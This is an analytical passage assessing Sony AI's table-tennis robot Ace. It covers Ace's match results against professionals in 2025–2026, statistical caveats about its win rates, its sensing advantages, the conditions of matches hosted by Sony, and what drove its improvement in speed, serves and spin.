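In December 2025, Ace played two elite players and two professionals who had never faced it before. It beat both elite players and one of the professionals, Mayuka Taira. According to Sony AI's list of players, the other professional new to Ace was Kazuhiro Yoshimura, so he must have beaten it. The list also includes two elite players, Akito Saeki and Rui Takenaka, who had faced Ace before and took part again in December. The press release does not include their results. Dunham (2026) reports that Takenaka has both won and lost matches against Ace, but does not say when.

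Between February and April 2026, Ace played eight professionals in nine sessions and won at least one match against seven of them. Each session had two to four best-of-three matches. The table gives the results from Sony AI's June post, plus Ace's share of the points, calculated from the game scores. The five sessions marked "No" were internal assessments without external umpires.

| Date (2026) | Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Win rate | Points Ace won | External umpires |
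|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nagao | 195 (women) | 3 of 3 | 100% | 62% | No |
| 26 February | Shiomi | 32 (women) | 3 of 4 | 75% | 59% | No |
| 4 March | Ono | 296 (men) | 0 of 3 | 0% | 37% | No |
| 18 March | Shiomi | 32 (women) | 2 of 2 | 100% | 66% | No |
| 18 March | Okano | 179 (men) | 2 of 2 | 100% | 77% | No |
| 25 March | Kihara | 13 (women) | 3 of 3 | 100% | 68% | Yes |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 1 of 3 | 33% | 55% | Yes |
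| 25 March | Igarashi | 211 (men) | 1 of 2 | 50% | 52% | Yes |
| 21 April | Hirano | 5 (women) | 2 of 2 | 100% | 70% | Yes |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches. This summarises its results better than saying it won at least one match against seven of its eight opponents, which is a lenient standard when most opponents play several matches. A robot with a 40 per cent chance of winning each match would win at least one of three about 78 per cent of the time.

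The best rankings also make some opponents look stronger than they were in 2026. Miu Hirano reached fifth in 2017 but was 31st in April 2026. Miyuu Kihara, at 26th, was the highest-ranked player Ace had beaten. Nagao, Shiomi and Ryuzaki no longer had a world ranking.

Playing without umpires does not seem to have helped Ace. It won a similar share of its matches in the internal sessions (10 of 14) and in the others (7 of 10), although the opponents were different.

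Four games ended 11–10, although international rules require a two-point lead to win. Sony AI says that the matches followed "official competition rules", presumably those of the Japanese professional league, which Nature Asia reports were used for the April 2025 matches. Without a two-point rule, a single lucky bounce can decide a close game. Ace lost its first match against Igarashi 10–11 in the third game.

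#### Women and men

Sony AI concludes that Ace can consistently outperform professional players. That is a fair description of its results against the women, against whom it won 13 of 14 matches and 64 per cent of the points. Against the men, Ace won 4 of 10 matches and 52 per cent of the points, so it was about even with them. Its results also varied a lot from one man to another. Ace beat Okano easily, lost every game to Ono, and lost two of three matches to Ryuzaki despite winning most of the points.

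Hirano's assessment after losing to Ace fits the same pattern. She told Sony AI that the robot could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. She said it made no mistakes in a steady rally, but that a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence.

Her estimate for women is possible but untested, because Ace has not played anyone currently in the top ten. It won all five matches against Kihara and Hirano, losing only one of the 11 games. Her estimate for men looks generous, because a man ranked 50th should usually beat players whose best rankings were between 99th and 296th, but Ace only broke even with them.

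#### Did Ace really improve?

The match results alone are weaker evidence of improvement than they look. If Ace had already had a 71 per cent chance of winning each match against a professional in April 2025, matching its 2026 win rate, it would still have had about an 8 per cent chance of losing both of its matches. The results of individual games are stronger evidence. Ace won 1 of 7 games against professionals in 2025 and 37 of 53 in 2026. With a 70 per cent chance of winning each game, it would have had only about a 0.4 per cent chance of winning one or none of seven. However, that calculation treats the games as independent, which they are not, and Ace faced different opponents in the two years.

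The best evidence is Sony AI's comparison of the ball's speed and spin in both sets of matches, which found that Ace hit faster shots with more spin in 2026. Neither luck nor weaker opponents seems likely to explain that change.

### Were the matches fair?

Sony AI limited the arm's speed and reach for fairness, but this does not address John Billingsley's objection to Ace's all-seeing cameras. Ace still has an advantage in sensing, and Peter Dürr himself told Dunham that its reaction time and reading of spin were "superhuman".

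Ace reacts much faster than a human. Mukai and colleagues cite an average of 0.66 seconds between an opponent's hit and a top player's return. A human's reaction takes up about a third of that time, and Ace's delay only 3 per cent. People partly compensate by reading the stroke before the ball leaves the racket, which Ace's policy apparently cannot do. Sony AI could measure how much the fast sensing helps by delaying the measurements, retraining the policy and playing again, but it reports no such test.

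Ace's cameras probably explain part of why it can compete with professionals at all, but they cannot explain much of its improvement between 2025 and 2026. Its sensing was already far faster than a human's in April 2025, when it lost to both professionals, and the sensing changed little afterwards.

Kartikeya Walia, the engineering lecturer, writes on Robohub that people combine perception, movement and strategy in ways that remain hard to replicate. Despite his criticism, Billingsley told O'Brien that "true progress comes out of contests".

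#### Opponents who did not know the robot

All eight professionals in 2026 were playing Ace for the first time, as were both professionals in April 2025 and at least three of the five elite players. A newcomer has to get used to an opponent with no body to watch. Dunham quotes Taira as saying that Ace shows no emotion, so she could not sense which shots it disliked. Hirano said that against a person, she can guess what the opponent expects after a short serve and play a long one next, but she had no idea what the robot was "thinking".

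This would be a serious problem for Sony AI's conclusions if players soon worked Ace out. Dürr told Dunham that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, and that the team is working on this. Takenaka found one such weakness, in Ace's returns of serves with little spin, and credited it with a win. (Serves with complex spin had the opposite effect, because Ace sent complex spin back.)

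The 2026 scores show only a weak sign that opponents adapted to Ace. If Sony AI lists the matches in the order of play, Ace won 6 of 8 first matches against new opponents and 9 of 14 later matches in the same sessions. Ryuzaki improved most clearly, losing his first match 3–11, 2–11 and then winning the next two. Kihara also came closer with each match and took a game in the third. Igarashi, however, won first and then lost.

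Shiomi is the only professional in the table who came back for a second session. She won one of four matches in February and neither of two in March, when she also won a smaller share of the points. She knew the robot by then, but at least its serves had changed. An afternoon is also a short time to study an opponent, and professionals normally prepare with video and practice partners.

Matches against players with long experience of Ace would be a better test. If such players kept losing to an unchanged policy, unfamiliarity would no longer be a good explanation for their losses. The coach Yamato Kawamata has played Ace since late 2023, and the elite player Miyu Sasaki has returned for multiple matches since April 2025, but Sony AI's pages do not give their results over time.

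#### Matches hosted by Sony

Sony built the court at its Tokyo headquarters, and its partner Victas, a maker of table tennis equipment, helped recruit the players. Sony therefore controlled the setting and had a strong interest in the outcome. It had also aimed to get its first win against a ranked professional by the time the *Nature* article came out.

Outright manipulation is unlikely because umpires from the Japanese Table Tennis Association judged the April 2025 matches and reviewers for *Nature* examined the results. Sony AI also published unfavorable scores, including Ace's three defeats by Ono, a male player ranked 357th in the world in April 2026.

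Subtler effects are harder to rule out. Sony AI does not explain why some opponents played two matches and others three or four. If the team or the player could decide on the day whether to continue, the totals might favour one side. The April press release counted only the three umpired opponents from March, so readers did not learn about Ono until June. The players also had little at stake, since they volunteered their time, whereas a league match affects a player's income and ranking.

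Guilherme Maeda, who leads the evaluation, told Sony AI that warm-up, fatigue and confidence can affect the outcome of a match. The robot does not get tired or discouraged, which would help it when an opponent plays three matches in a row. An outside organizer could reduce most of these problems by choosing the opponents, fixing the number of matches in advance and letting the players practise against Ace first.

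### What caused the improvement

The team changed Ace's training, hardware and ball detection between April 2025 and the matches of 2026. It enlarged the networks, added the reward for early positioning, added practice shots from stronger players and updated all three physics models. It also fitted more powerful motors to the first two joints and took over 4 kilograms off the robot's base with topology optimization, in which software removes material from a part where doing so barely reduces its stiffness. Ball detection became 1.5 milliseconds faster.

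Sony AI says that it could improve Ace "mostly through retraining rather than redesigning". This is an advantage of learned control, since engineers did not have to rewrite rules for each new type of shot. However, Sony AI's post does not show how much each change contributed, because it includes no test that changed only one part of the system.

The faster ball detection was probably a minor factor, because a ball at 20 m/s moves only 3 centimetres in 1.5 milliseconds. The new hardware probably mattered more. Sony AI says it greatly improved acceleration in the second joint, which allowed more aggressive shots and especially more spin.

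Ace may have beaten Taira in December without the new motors. Torrente and colleagues list higher limits on joint acceleration as the main change to the serves in February 2026, and those limits may have come with the motors. But that win was one match, and the team may have fitted the motors earlier and raised the limits later.

Dividing the credit would be difficult even with good tests, because the changes depend on one another. A stronger motor helps only if the team retrains the policy on a simulated arm with the same motor. Practice against faster balls may help little if the arm cannot reach them in time.

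A useful experiment would train a policy for each combination of old or new training method and old or new arm, then test all four policies on the same balls from a launcher. The results would show how much the new training helps on each arm. A simpler step would be for Sony AI to publish the 2026 return rate at each level of spin, as it did for April 2025.

#### The part played by the serves

Ace probably won some of its matches because of its serves, which reinforcement learning did not produce. In April 2025, Ace scored 16 direct points from serves against the elite players, who together scored 8. In March and April 2026, about a fifth of Ace's serves won the point outright.

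Ace could win most of its matches by serving better than its opponents, even if it were only their equal in rallies. As a rough calculation, suppose Ace wins a fifth of its service points directly, its opponent wins a tenth of its own directly, and they split all other points evenly. Ace then wins 52.5 per cent of all points. Ignoring the rule that a game must be won by two points, that gives it about 59 per cent of games to 11 and 64 per cent of best-of-three matches.

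Ace's serves cannot fully explain its wins. In February 2026, it won six of seven matches against Nagao and Shiomi even though its serves won hardly any points directly. However, direct points don't count serves that force a weak return. Points won in long rallies would be a better measure of the policy than match scores, but Sony AI does not report them separately.

#### The remaining gap in spin

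Sony AI found that Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals it played in 2026 but cannot match their highest spin. This seems to conflict with Peter Stone's statement to Sony AI in April that Ace had caught up with people in both force and spin. He was comparing the current Ace with the version in the *Nature* article and may have been thinking of the elite players, who produced substantially less spin than the 2026 professionals.

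The company suggests that more spin could take Ace further up the professional ranks. It is unclear why Ace produces less spin than professionals in rallies, but the motors' top speed probably doesn't fully explain it. In February 2026, Ace's serves had more spin than those of the professionals it faced, so the arm can brush the ball very fast when it has time for a planned swing. In a rally, Ace has less time and must reverse the rotation of an incoming topspin ball to send topspin back. Professionals have the same problem and still produce more spin, which suggests that better strokes, and not just stronger motors, could close part of the gap.
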